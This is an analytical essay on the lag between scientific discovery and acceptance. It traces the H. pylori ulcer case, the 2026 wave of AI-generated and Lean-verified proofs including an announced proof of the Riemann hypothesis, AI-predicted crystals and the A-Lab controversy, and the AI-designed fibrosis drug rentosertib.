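The 17-year figure measures how long it takes to reach half of patients, and is calculated by assuming that use grows in a straight line. It leaves out all the research before the main trial. Doctors did not necessarily spend those 17 years disbelieving the evidence, because a screening programme also needs money, staff and patients who attend. Zoë Slote Morris and colleagues reviewed 23 studies of such lags in 2011 and found that they used different start and end points, so even matching estimates did not measure the same thing.

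Practice can change much faster. On 16 June 2020 the British RECOVERY trial announced that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, had cut the death rate among ventilated COVID-19 patients from 41 to 29 per cent. The National Health Service adopted it the same day. Hospitals already had the drug, and doctors treating these patients were watching for the result.

### Helicobacter pylori and ulcers

Doctors' resistance to the discovery that a bacterium causes most stomach and duodenal ulcers is the usual example of medical stubbornness. Robin Warren, a pathologist in Perth, Australia, had been seeing curved bacteria in samples of inflamed stomach lining since 1979. Barry Marshall, a trainee physician, joined him, and they tried to grow the bacteria from patients' biopsies. The laboratory had been throwing the culture plates away after two days. Over the Easter holiday of 1982, one stayed in the incubator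 for five days, and the slow-growing *Helicobacter pylori* appeared.

*The Lancet* published two letters from Warren and Marshall about the stomach bacterium now called *Helicobacter pylori* in June 1983, and their full study of 100 patients a year later. In that study, all 13 patients with duodenal ulcers had the bacterium. The Australian gastroenterologists' society rejected 11 of the 67 abstracts submitted for its 1983 meeting, including Marshall's.

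Doctors had good reasons to doubt that bacteria caused ulcers. Most infected people never get an ulcer, and the bacteria might have settled in tissue that was already damaged. In 1954 an American pathologist had looked for such bacteria in over a thousand stomach samples and found none, probably because he used an unsuitable stain. Drugs that reduce stomach acid healed ulcers, as the accepted theory predicted, although the ulcers usually came back when patients stopped taking them. In 1984 Marshall drank a culture of the bacteria and developed gastritis, an inflammation of the stomach. This was evidence that the infection could cause inflammation, but he did not get an ulcer.

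The decisive question was whether killing the bacteria stopped ulcers from returning. To answer it, researchers had to find drugs that cleared the infection, heal the ulcers and then wait to see whether they came back.

| Trial | Patients compared | Duodenal ulcers that returned within about a year |
|---|---|---|
| Marshall and colleagues, 1988 | Infection persisted / infection cleared | 84% / 21% |
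| Graham and colleagues, 1992 | Acid-reducing drug alone / with bismuth and two antibiotics | 95% / 12% |
| Hentschel and colleagues, 1993 | Acid-reducing drug and placebo / with two antibiotics | 86% / 8% |

Marshall's trial randomly assigned its 100 patients to treatments, but the figures in the table compare those who lost the infection with those who kept it. Patients who lost it might have differed in other ways, such as taking their pills more reliably. Many had also received bismuth, which can itself help ulcers heal. Hentschel's group in Vienna removed both problems by comparing the randomised groups directly and leaving out bismuth. A sceptic could still reasonably have asked for another trial in 1988, but had little left to object to by 1993.

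In February 1994 a panel of the US National Institutes of Health recommended antibiotics for all ulcer patients infected with Helicobacter pylori. But according to the US Centers for Disease Control, only about 5 per cent of American ulcer patients were receiving antibiotics in 1995. In 1997 the agency began a campaign to inform doctors and the public.

The physician Kimball Atwood argued in 2004 that the story that doctors ostracised Marshall is a myth, and that medicine accepted his idea about as fast as the evidence allowed. He is mostly right about specialists, since the consensus came a year after the best trial. The time it took to get that trial is harder to defend. The trial, in Vienna, used ranitidine, amoxicillin and metronidazole, which were all on sale by 1982. If researchers had started in 1985 and needed two years to find the right combination, they could have had the result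 by about 1990. Companies earning billions from drugs that patients took for years had little reason to pay for research into a two-week cure.

With differences this large, a trial of twenty people would probably have been convincing. If ulcers returned in nine of ten untreated patients and one of ten treated ones, chance alone would produce such a gap in only about one in a thousand trials. More patients would not have helped much, because researchers still had to wait for the ulcers to return. This wait is a serial bottleneck, a step that must finish before the next can start, and extra workers cannot remove it.

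Most of the time from 1984 to 1993 therefore went to experiments, though perhaps three of those years were avoidable. After 1994 the delay was in getting the news to a large number of family doctors and their patients. The retirement of older specialists mattered less than the popular story implies. Many of the specialists who endorsed antibiotics in 1994 had changed their minds after spending their working lives treating ulcers as a problem of acid.

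## Mathematical proofs made by AI in 2026

Mathematicians can judge a new proof without waiting for more evidence, as doctors had to wait to see whether ulcers returned and geologists had to wait for ships to survey the Pacific. The whole argument is available on the day it appears, so the delay in absorbing it is mostly the time people take to read it. Reading a proof used to be how mathematicians learned both whether it was correct and why the theorem was true. In 2026, checking a proof became separate from understanding it, because AI systems began to produce proofs that computers could verify within a day but that nobody could explain.

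### How a computer checks a proof

A formal proof is code in which every step is small enough for a program to check. The most popular program for this is Lean. For example, Lean defines 4 as the fourth number after 0, and it proves that 2 + 2 = 4 by replacing each symbol with its definition until both sides are identical. Long proofs contain millions of such steps, and a small core program called the kernel checks them all. Authors can build on Mathlib, a large library of definitions and theorems in Lean.

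Lean does not check whether a theorem states what its author intended. If somebody gets the definition of a prime number wrong, Lean will accept a valid proof about the wrong numbers. People still have to read the definitions and the final statement, but these may fill only a page even if the proof would fill thousands.

Translating an ordinary proof into code used to be slow work that required experts. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly column on mathematics and AI, describes how quickly this changed. Meta's attempt to formalize 26 textbooks, published in May 2026, was full of errors. In early September Anthropic announced that a swarm of AI agents had formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, using about 13 million lines of code, and experts concluded that the formalization worked. By 9 November the company could do it in 30 hours.

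### Tao's five stages

Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, lectured on the consequences in July 2026. The written version, *Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Tao, 2026), starts with the obvious goal of solving as many open problems as possible and revises it four times. Many claimed solutions are wrong, so somebody must verify them. A verified proof may be unreadable, so somebody must explain it. Even a readable proof adds little until other mathematicians digest it and use it in their own work. Finally, the important results have to enter the textbooks, a stage Tao calls canonicalization.

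| Stage | What has to happen | Place in the absorption lag |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | A person or program finds a proof | Before publication |
| Verification | Referees or a program establish that it is correct | Verification |
| Exposition | Somebody writes it so that specialists can follow it | Formerly part of publication |
| Digestion | Other mathematicians accept it, value it and use it | Acceptance and the start of integration |
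| Canonicalization | Textbooks teach it in its best form | The end of integration |

The fourth stage fits only loosely, because specialists can accept a theorem as correct without having digested its proof. When checking a proof depended on readers, acceptance had to wait until at least a few experts understood the argument. A formal proof removes this condition, so specialists can accept a theorem once its proof is verified, even if they have barely begun to digest it.

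During canonicalization, mathematicians restate a result at its natural level of generality, replace its first proof with a better one and connect it to neighbouring results. Tao considers this the slowest stage, the most valuable and the hardest to optimize with AI, because it needs broad agreement among people. He is surely right that it needs agreement. But looking for a shorter proof or a more general statement is ordinary mathematical work, and he gives no reason to think AI will be worse at this than at finding the first proof.

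According to Tao, AI-written proofs often dwell on trivial steps and hurry through the new ones. Even a well-written one can lack the signs human authors usually leave of what they found hard, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma. Readers use these signs to decide where to slow down. However, AI systems did fairly well in First Proof, a test Tao cites in which experts refereed their solutions to ten unpublished research problems for correctness and exposition. For seven of the ten, at least one system produced a solution that needed at most minor revisions.

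Tao expected "proof indigestion", in which proofs would pile up at each stage faster than people could deal with them. The Erdős problems website already had dozens of AI-generated proofs. Many had no expert volunteer to check them, and several came from people who said they were not qualified to check them. Tao also warned in August that mathematicians might soon face a verified proof of a major result that nobody understood well enough to explain, and such a proof appeared three months later.

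### The October release

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on open problems from most areas of mathematics. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reviewed the release four days later. OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems and published results on 372 of them, or roughly 9 per cent. It classed 63 per cent of these, about 234 problems, as fully solved, and had solved special cases of another 27 per cent. An average result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, at a cost Leech and colleagues estimated very roughly at 100 to 1,000 dollars.

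Most of the problems came without a complete formal proof, though estimates of the share differ. Leech and colleagues report complete Lean certificates for 42 per cent, which is about 156 if the base is the 372 problems, as it is for their other percentages. Quanta Magazine gives about a third, which would be nearer 124. Nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. According to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, a newsletter on AI in science, the Lean expert Kevin Buzzard noted in mid-November that many of the results had still not gone through the standard tests.

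By 10 October, four days after releasing 722 manuscripts, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. These low counts are a poor guide to the final error rate, because few people can have read much of the release in that time. Some of the results also depend on one another. One 62-page paper answers a famous question in logic, whether an algorithm can always decide if a polynomial equation has a solution in fractions. It relies on two other new results from the same release, so a reader has to check all three papers to be sure of the answer.

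*100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (Proofs and Prompts blog, 2026) collects mathematicians' first reactions to the AI proofs, which give some idea of how long the proofs might take to digest. Henry Wilton, who cared about more than a dozen of the problems, expected that checking the proofs and trying to digest them would take months of work. At a glance, he found that the write-ups varied wildly in quality. A specialist who already knows the central idea can apparently begin to digest a proof overnight. Roman Sauer recognised a favourite trick of his own, replacing one kind of geometric object with another from a different field, in the solutions to two otherwise unrelated problems. He called the solutions "deeply creative".

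Leech and colleagues found that OpenAI had published its prompts and a summary of the model's attempts for only ten of the proofs. Tao had argued that authors help others digest a result by describing their false starts, so the other proofs are probably slower to learn from.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The most striking result in the October release was about the Riemann zeta function. For numbers $s$ greater than 1 it is the sum

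$$\zeta(s)=1+\frac{1}{2^s}+\frac{1}{3^s}+\frac{1}{4^s}+\cdots$$

and mathematicians extend it to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. The places where the function equals zero control how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Apart from some well-understood exceptions, all the zeros have real parts between 0 and 1. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that every one of them has real part exactly 1/2.

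If no zero has a real part above $\theta$, the number of primes below $x$ differs from the predicted number by at most roughly $x^{\theta}$. The October paper proved that no zero has a real part above $7/8$. Nobody had previously proved such a limit for any value below 1. Riemann's conjecture puts the limit at $1/2$. For $x=10^{16}$, ignoring factors that grow more slowly, the October bound allows an error of $10^{14}$ and Riemann's an error of $10^{8}$. There are about $2.8\times10^{14}$ primes in that range, so the October bound gives little information at this size, while Riemann's is very precise.

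The October result was the best available for just over six weeks. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis and of a generalized version, which he had found with the company's model Claude. He released it as about 17 million lines of Lean, without a readable paper. According to Torres, written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, which would take 68 years to read at ten pages a day. Alpöge could not explain the whole argument. He has said that he could not keep up with Claude near the end and did not know some of the theory it used well.

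The next day the people who maintain Lean and its library certified the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four checks:

1. The formal statement says what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. It was already in Mathlib, and experts in number theory had vetted it.
2. The code compiles without errors. Dozens of people had tried it.
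3. The code proves that statement and not a subtly different one. Two independent tools compared them.
4. The proof is valid. Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted it.

The last check guards against a bug in Lean itself. Two of the checkers come with formal proofs that, assuming standard set theory, they cannot accept a false proof. Most of this work took hours. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, a log of checks at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Sutherland (2026) records that all 175,187 files had compiled by 16:43 UTC on the day of the announcement. One independent checker went through the entire exported proof in under 28 minutes.

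*The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) points out that mathematicians usually need months to check a proof of this importance. Formal checking also required less trust than usual, because anybody with a large enough computer could repeat it without relying on Anthropic or a referee.

But a formal check covers only the code. In September OpenAI had announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down, and had released a written proof and a Lean version. Torres summarises a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, which found that the two do not correspond. Lean's approval of the code therefore did not show that the written argument, which people would read, was correct. Alpöge avoided this problem by publishing only code, but this left people without a written argument to read.

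### Attempts to explain it

*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online guide by Bartosz Naskręcki, makes the outline of the Riemann proof fairly clear. A zero with real part $\beta$ makes certain sums over the primes swing up and down by about $x^{\beta}$. The proof shows that one such sum stays below roughly $x^{1/2}$ throughout intervals from $Y$ to $Y^{3/2}$, for arbitrarily large $Y$. A zero with real part above 1/2 would eventually push the sum over that limit, so no such zero exists. The zeros are symmetrical about the line at 1/2, so there are none on the other side either.

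Number theorists know these steps well. The hard part is proving the upper bound on the sum. The proof does this with a chain of about $\sqrt{x}$ theta lifts, operations that carry highly symmetrical functions from one setting to another, and several other large theories from modern number theory.

Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, wrote a draft guide to the proof with help from three companies' AI tools. He posted a 164-page version the day after the announcement and a 265-page version the next day. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) derives the Riemann hypothesis from the main inequality but does not prove the inequality, which it reduces to thirteen numbered hypotheses. On 2 December, *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gave a much shorter derivation that still leaves one arithmetic bound unproved.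 Within two weeks of the announcement, mathematicians had a readable account of the familiar half of the proof, but the new half was still mostly in code.

On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again using Claude, posted a new version of the code with about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original length. Rubinstein found that it proves exactly the same theorems, and six kernels had accepted it by the following day. According to *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* (Jay, 2026), a report on the Chinese news site ifeng, the team expanded all the definitions into one long, flat argument, removed redundancies that the division into files had hidden, and packed it up again. Some parts needed entirely new arguments. Volunteers had been able to remove only about 8 per cent by deleting unused code.

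This is some evidence against Tao's view of canonicalization, since finding a better proof is part of that stage and Claude did much of it in five days. It is limited evidence, because fewer lines do not make an argument easier to follow. The same team also released an edition for readers, which has about 300,000 lines, roughly four times as many as the compact one. Jay reports that Claude wrote all the code and documentation in both editions, and that no mathematician had yet read the proof through.

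Many people want to understand the proof, and hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear the number theorist Jack Thorne talk about it, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. Torres reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects extracting the ideas to take years. Judging by the first two weeks, he could be too pessimistic, but nobody knows how hard the thirteen hypotheses will be to prove on paper.

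### Older results that were waiting

AI has also shortened the wait for verification of proofs written without it. In 2013 Harald Helfgott announced a proof of the ternary Goldbach conjecture, which states that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes. The first version had problems. Helfgott believed he had fixed them, but the argument eventually filled more than 500 pages, which made it hard to referee. Quanta Magazine reports that it had passed formal verification by 10 November 2026. Verification alone had taken thirteen years, and faster checking could have removed most of that delay.

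The classification of finite simple groups is a complete list of the basic building blocks of symmetry. Its proof fills tens of thousands of pages by many authors. Mathematicians relied on the theorem for decades before it was completely verified, even though no single person had fully understood the proof. In November 2026 a startup called Axiom Math announced a formal version. The company reported 96 errors in 47 published papers, but all were minor and correctable, and the mathematicians who had trusted the theorem turned out to be right.

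Fast checking can also save people from a wrong proof. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Another mathematician had been reading it for months. According to Torres, about eight hours after the draft became public, Vakil added that several people had found problems in it using AI models.

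The smoothest case comes from computer science. The 3SUM problem is to determine whether any three of $n$ given numbers add up to zero. Standard methods take about $n^2$ steps, and researchers had long assumed that no method could have a smaller exponent. They made a similar assumption about finding the shortest route between every pair of points in a network of $n$ points, which takes about $n^3$ steps by standard methods. In October 2026, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, by Alman and Vassilevska Williams, refuted both assumptions by lowering the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995. The practical effect is negligible, since the new exponent for 3SUM would save only about 1 per cent of the work with a million numbers. But theorists had used the two assumptions to argue that many other problems cannot have faster solutions, and the refutation immediately removed the basis for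 those arguments.

An internal Anthropic model found that proof. Vassilevska Williams explained in a note on the write-up that she and Alman then simplified and strengthened it. When their paper appeared, two experts therefore already understood the argument and could answer questions about it. Explanations don't have to lag behind AI-generated proofs if specialists work on the proofs before publishing them.

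### Rationing attention

The organisers of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, have tried to make this kind of preparation compulsory. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies*, the programme committee says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Under its experimental rules, each author may submit at most five papers. Submissions and their authors' names are public, and each submission needs a video of an author explaining the work. Authors and reviewers may use AI.

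The two previous conferences each drew about 800 submissions, but the public list for 2027 had 1,665 in November. If each paper received three reviews, a number chosen only for illustration, reviewers would have to write about 5,000 reports instead of 2,400. Submissions rose despite the limit of five papers, though they might have risen more without it. Lehalle (2026) reports in *When Proofs Are Abundant, What Is a Paper For?* that several journals have stopped considering any new manuscripts because they received so many automated ones.

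The video requirement resembles Tao's suggested rule of thumb that people should publish a result only if they can give a clear, expert-level talk on it. By that standard, Alpöge's proof was not ready for publication in November. The rule would protect readers' time, but it could have delayed the news that the Riemann hypothesis is true, which was immediately useful to others.

Mathematicians set out common principles in the Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics, published on 2 June 2026 after a workshop in the Netherlands the year before. The International Mathematical Union endorsed the declaration, which has 23 recommendations for mathematicians, their organisations and funders, and policymakers. Under these recommendations, authors should disclose the tools they used, give precise references and provide formal proofs where feasible, so that reviewers have less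 to do. The declaration also states that credit and responsibility belong to people, not automated systems. It has no means of enforcement, and many mathematicians think AI companies have ignored it.

### Is an unexplained proof an advance?

In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede argue that a proof must be intelligible and shareable to serve its purpose. In their view, proof is special because it gives each person a reason to believe a theorem without trusting anyone else, since each person can in principle check the proof alone.

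The classification of finite simple groups is an awkward case for this argument, because mathematicians counted it as an advance while taking most of it on trust. A formal proof may be easier to verify independently, since a sceptic can rerun the checks or write a new checker without anyone's permission. But the philosophers' argument is stronger for the Riemann proof in one respect, because perhaps nobody has ever thought through some parts of it, whereas somebody understood each part of the classification in order to write it.

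*The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (Gamburd, 2026), written after the Navier–Stokes announcement, ranks proofs by how much of them a person has followed. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to check nearly two thousand cases for their proof that four colours are enough for any map. Some philosophers objected, but people had devised the strategy, and the computer's work was tedious rather than deep. Haken said later that the computer could have printed the full proof on perhaps 30,000 pages, "but who wanted to see it?" Gamburd places the turning point at proofs too vast and tangled for anyone to understand in a lifetime. He expected AI to produce such proofs before long, because training rewards a model when a proof checker accepts its proof, whether or not people can read it.

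Alpöge's first version looked like the proof Gamburd feared, but Sernau's version shows that nearly all of its length was avoidable, which weakens the comparison. The incentive Gamburd describes still remains. Nobody has to shorten a proof for it to pass, and few theorems will attract as much effort as this one did.

On the day of the announcement, the Association for Human Mathematics sided with the philosophers in its *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). It objected that no mathematician could be fully certain the proof was correct. This objection became much weaker the next day, when the Lean communities certified the proof. The association's better argument is that the Riemann hypothesis was valuable mainly because it guided the development of large areas of mathematics. People who tried to prove it built new theories, and a proof in code does not replace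 what they might have learned from further attempts.

Lehalle makes a related complaint about formal proofs in general. A good paper explains why its authors chose a problem and an approach, which steps are weak and might be improved, and which are strong enough to use elsewhere. Lean code contains all the steps but doesn't show which ones matter.

Others expect the proof's ideas to become clear. The Lean and Mathlib communities ended their certification by saying they looked forward to explaining what is new in the proof. Torres notes that the number theorists Hector Pasten and Carlo Pagano have already discussed what those ideas could lead to. Alpöge expected much shorter arguments to follow quickly, and so far they have. To settle the matter, somebody would have to prove something else using the method, not just the conclusion.

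### Many steps, none of them missing

Stent called a discovery premature when no series of simple logical steps connects it to canonical knowledge. He wanted to explain what scientists do next, so the steps have to be ones that a specialist can take. If steps that only a program can follow also counted, no formally proved theorem could be premature, because a formal proof is a series of logical steps from the axioms to the theorem. One checker that Rubinstein ran on the Riemann proof had to go through 1,484,729 separate definitions and lemmas. Each inference is trivial for a program, but the larger steps that a number theorist would want to follow, like the chain of theta lifts, are not simple for anyone.

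The proof is closer to canonical knowledge than readers might expect from its 17 million lines. According to Jay, volunteers who analysed the original code found that the final argument makes up only 6.6 per cent of it. The rest builds the tools the argument needs, and much of it is established mathematics that nobody had yet put into Lean.

The Riemann hypothesis itself was never premature. As Yates points out, mathematicians had already proved hundreds of theorems that begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true", and all of them now hold without the "if". In that sense, number theorists had integrated the statement long before anyone proved it, and they accepted the result in about a day. Some cited the announcement before the end of the month, including in *Simple zeros of the Riemann zeta-function* (2026), which addresses a question the hypothesis does not answer. However, mathematicians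 have barely started to integrate the method of proof.

The method lacks a connecting result, namely an account of the main inequality that specialists can follow. Chemists in 1916 could not have said what discovery would make Polanyi's theory respectable, but number theorists have a list of thirteen hypotheses to work through and know from Lean that the inequality at the end of it is true.

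## Materials and drug candidates predicted by AI

Number theorists knew within a day that the Riemann proof was correct because programs could check it. No program can certify that a predicted crystal will form or that a new drug will help patients, so people have to make the crystal or test the drug in patients. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) write in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* that a proof checker reports an error within seconds, while an attempt to make a new material can take months and gives a result that people still have to interpret.

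### GNoME's 381,000 crystals

In November 2023 Google DeepMind (2023) announced that its system GNoME had predicted 2.2 million new crystal structures, which it called equivalent to about 800 years' worth of knowledge. Merchant, Batzner and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*, explain what they meant by a stable crystal. Its atoms must not be able to reach a lower energy by rearranging themselves into some mixture of other compounds. For a given overall composition, the test is the sign of

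$$\Delta E = E_{\text{crystal}}-\min\sum_i x_iE_i$$

where $E$ is energy per atom, $x_i$ is the share of the atoms in competing compound $i$, and the minimum is over all possible mixtures. If $\Delta E$ is negative, the crystal is stable, at least at absolute zero.

GNoME generated over a billion candidates by swapping some of the elements in known crystals for others. It also worked from chemical formulas alone, trying 100 random arrangements of the atoms for each promising formula. A neural network estimated the candidates' energies and discarded most of them. The team calculated the energies of the rest with density functional theory, a standard approximation to quantum mechanics, and used the results to retrain the network. After six rounds, over 80 per cent of the element-swapped crystals that the network picked were stable according to the calculations, compared with under 6 per cent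 at the start.

The new crystals also had to be stable relative to each other, which left 381,000 of the 2.2 million on the final list. The 80 per cent success rate was for predicting the result of another calculation. As laboratory evidence, Merchant and colleagues reported that 736 of their structures matched crystals that other researchers had made independently. That is about 0.2 per cent of the list, but it is not a success rate, because nobody knows how many of the others chemists had tried and failed to make.

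### Trivial variants

The chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined part of the list in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery* (2024) and found "scant evidence" of compounds that were new, believable and useful. Many of the listed structures require very similar metals to occupy separate positions in the crystal. In DyHo₂Rh₉, for example, dysprosium and holmium each have their own fixed positions. In a real sample the two would almost certainly mix at random, making the product an ordinary member of a family that chemists already know.

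GNoME's calculations missed this because they describe crystals at absolute zero, and disorder lowers the free energy only at higher temperatures. When two elements share a set of positions equally and at random, the free energy falls by $k_BT\ln2$ per position, where $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant and $T$ is the absolute temperature. In a furnace at 1,000 °C, that is about 0.076 electronvolts, which can easily exceed the energy saved by keeping two nearly identical metals in separate positions.

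Almost 11 per cent of the entries contained highly radioactive elements such as actinium, which occurs in ores only in trace amounts. Cheetham and Seshadri also picked ten entries at random and found that each had essentially the same structure as a known compound. Ten is a small sample, but if fewer than 74 per cent of the entries had such a counterpart, the chance of ten out of ten would be under 5 per cent. According to Silicon Republic, DeepMind told The Register that it stood by "all claims" in the paper.

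A variant of a known compound can still be valuable. Cheetham and Seshadri say that most breakthroughs in materials have come from exploring compounds already on record, so a list ten times longer would help if chemists could make the compounds on it.

### The A-Lab

A robotic laboratory at Berkeley seemed to show that materials predicted by computer could be made. In *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) chose compounds listed in the Materials Project, a public database, as predicted to be stable or nearly stable, and cross-checked them against DeepMind's data. For each target, a model trained on published syntheses suggested up to five recipes. Robots mixed and heated the powders, then measured how the product scattered X-rays, which depends on how its atoms are arranged. Programs compared the pattern with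 those of known and predicted crystals. If less than half of the product was the target, another program used the result to choose the next recipe. Szymanski and colleagues originally reported making 41 new compounds from 58 targets in 17 days.

Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, re-examined the A-Lab's X-ray data and concluded that none of the compounds was new. About two thirds were probably known, disordered versions of the predicted compounds, and most of the others were also in the literature. The ordered and disordered forms of a compound produce nearly the same X-ray pattern, except for some faint extra lines, and the A-Lab's software looked only for ordered structures. Robert Palgrave, one of the critics, told VentureBeat that some of the fitted models were "utterly, completely different" from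 the data. Gerbrand Ceder, who led the Berkeley group, soon acknowledged that the system still needed people to check its work.

Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues published the formal correction, *Author Correction*, in 2026. They say that by "new" they had meant new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". After reanalysing the patterns by hand, they now counted 36 successes from 57 targets. They had dropped four compounds as inconclusive and one because it had been in the training data by mistake. The paper's title now has "inorganic materials" in place of "novel materials".

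The two sides now disagree less about what the experiments produced than about how to classify it. Szymanski and colleagues count a partly disordered version of the target as a success, while Leeman and colleagues regard it as a different material. The looser definition is reasonable for judging whether robots can carry out a synthesis. But the 2023 paper was famous for reporting new materials, and little of that claim has held up.

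### What chemists have made since

In November 2026, Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues at the University of Florida published a stricter test, *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*. They took 34 predicted compounds from three public databases and tried to make them by melting the elements together in an electric arc. They reheated some of the samples for a week at 1,000 °C to give the atoms time to settle into order.

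Eight of the 34 compounds formed an ordered structure that was the predicted one or close to it in energy. Chemists had already reported three of these. Only three of the other five were entirely new, and all three contain platinum, so they would need remarkable properties to be worth using. Most of the failures were disordered versions or mixtures of other substances. Of the 31 targets listed in more than one database, 14 were stable according to one and unstable according to another. The targets did not come from GNoME's list, so its success rate could be different.

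The group also found a rule for choosing better targets. Eleven of the 34 had a low predicted chance of disorder, were stable according to one particular database, and had no vibrations that would make the structure collapse. All eight successes were among these eleven. The researchers derived the rule from the same results it explains, so it needs to be tested on new compounds, but applying it would take almost no work.

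Chemical knowledge seems to help at least as much. Di Gianluca and colleagues describe an earlier project in which Gautier and co-workers tried to make 16 compounds from one well-understood family and succeeded with 15. In a similar project, attempts to make 15 sulphides and selenides all failed.

Generative AI has had the same trouble with disorder. Microsoft presented a compound of tantalum, chromium and oxygen as proof that its MatterGen system could invent materials. Chemists had made the disordered form in 1971. *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions* (Juelsholt, 2026) reports that the compound was in MatterGen's training data.

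These tests show only whether a compound forms. Merchant and colleagues picked out 528 crystals on their list that might conduct lithium ions well enough for batteries. But a battery material must also remain stable next to the electrodes and be practical to manufacture, and Bisht and colleagues point out that no single calculation covers all these requirements. Cheetham and Seshadri argued in 2024, in a passage quoted by The Stack, that the entries on the list "cannot yet be regarded as materials", since nobody had shown that any of them did anything useful.

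### Rentosertib

Drug candidates have to pass a longer series of tests than materials do. One candidate, rentosertib, is meant to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and typically kills within two to four years of diagnosis. The company Insilico Medicine used an AI program to search biological data and papers for a protein that drives the scarring. The program ranked the enzyme TNIK first, and another program designed molecules to block it.

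| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2019 | Insilico starts the search that leads to TNIK |
| Early 2021 | It chooses the molecule to develop |
| Late 2021 | Healthy volunteers take the first doses |
| 2023–2024 | Patients take it in a Phase IIa trial |
| 2025 | *Nature Medicine* publishes the results |
| July 2026 | Insilico starts a Phase III trial |

The design work took about 18 months. Insilico Medicine (2026) puts the usual time for this stage at two and a half to four years, so AI may have saved one to two and a half years. Safety studies and trials have since taken more than five years and are still under way. In Phase III, 320 patients will take either the drug or a placebo for 52 weeks. If recruiting them takes a year, the last patient will finish in the middle of 2028, about nine years after the project began. Reaching that point would have taken about eleven and a half years if the design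 had taken four, so AI would have cut the total by about a fifth at most. Designing the molecule instantly would have saved only another year and a half.

Insilico also saved time through a regulatory choice that has little to do with AI. According to Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF*, the company decided to skip the intermediate Phase IIb in China and planned a separate Phase IIb/III study in the United States. Skipping Phase IIb makes the Chinese Phase III trial riskier, because there is little evidence behind it.

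In the Phase IIa trial, 71 patients at 22 Chinese sites received a placebo or one of three doses for 12 weeks. The trial mainly tested safety, and side effects were about equally common in every group. The researchers also measured how much air patients could breathe out after a full breath. This volume rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in patients on the highest once-daily dose and fell by 20.3 millilitres in those on the placebo.

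That is encouraging, but each group had only about 18 people. The published 95 per cent confidence intervals were roughly 11 to 186 millilitres for the drug and −116 to 76 for the placebo. Combining them gives a difference between the groups of about 119 millilitres, with an interval from −11 to 248, so chance could still explain it. PUMCH, the hospital that led the trial, went too far when it announced in *New Hope for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis* (2025) that the study had demonstrated a favourable "efficacy" profile.

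As of July 2026, rentosertib was an experimental drug entering Phase III, its decisive trial. Insilico's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, told reporters that it would be the first of its kind if it beat existing treatment and changed the course of the disease (Proffitt, 2026, *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*). The trial compares the drug with placebo, so it will not directly show whether rentosertib beats existing treatment. Of the 31 molecules Insilico has chosen for development, only rentosertib has reached Phase III.

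### The backlog of untested ideas

A survey suggests that many scientists now have more ideas than they can test. Codreanu and colleagues questioned 637 scientists in the United States and Britain for *AI in Science: Early Insights*, a September 2026 study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. The scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41 per cent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25 per cent said it had shrunk. Codreanu told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that discovery still depends on tasks AI may not yet do well. Hall likewise reports that AI was helping less in the laboratory, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*.

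With 637 answers, a gap of 16 percentage points is too large to be sampling error, although scientists who like AI may have been more willing to respond. The number of hours saved is less reliable. In a 2025 trial by the evaluation group METR, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them about 20 per cent faster, but they had taken 19 per cent longer. Those tools are long out of date, but people may be no better now at judging how long a task would have taken without help.

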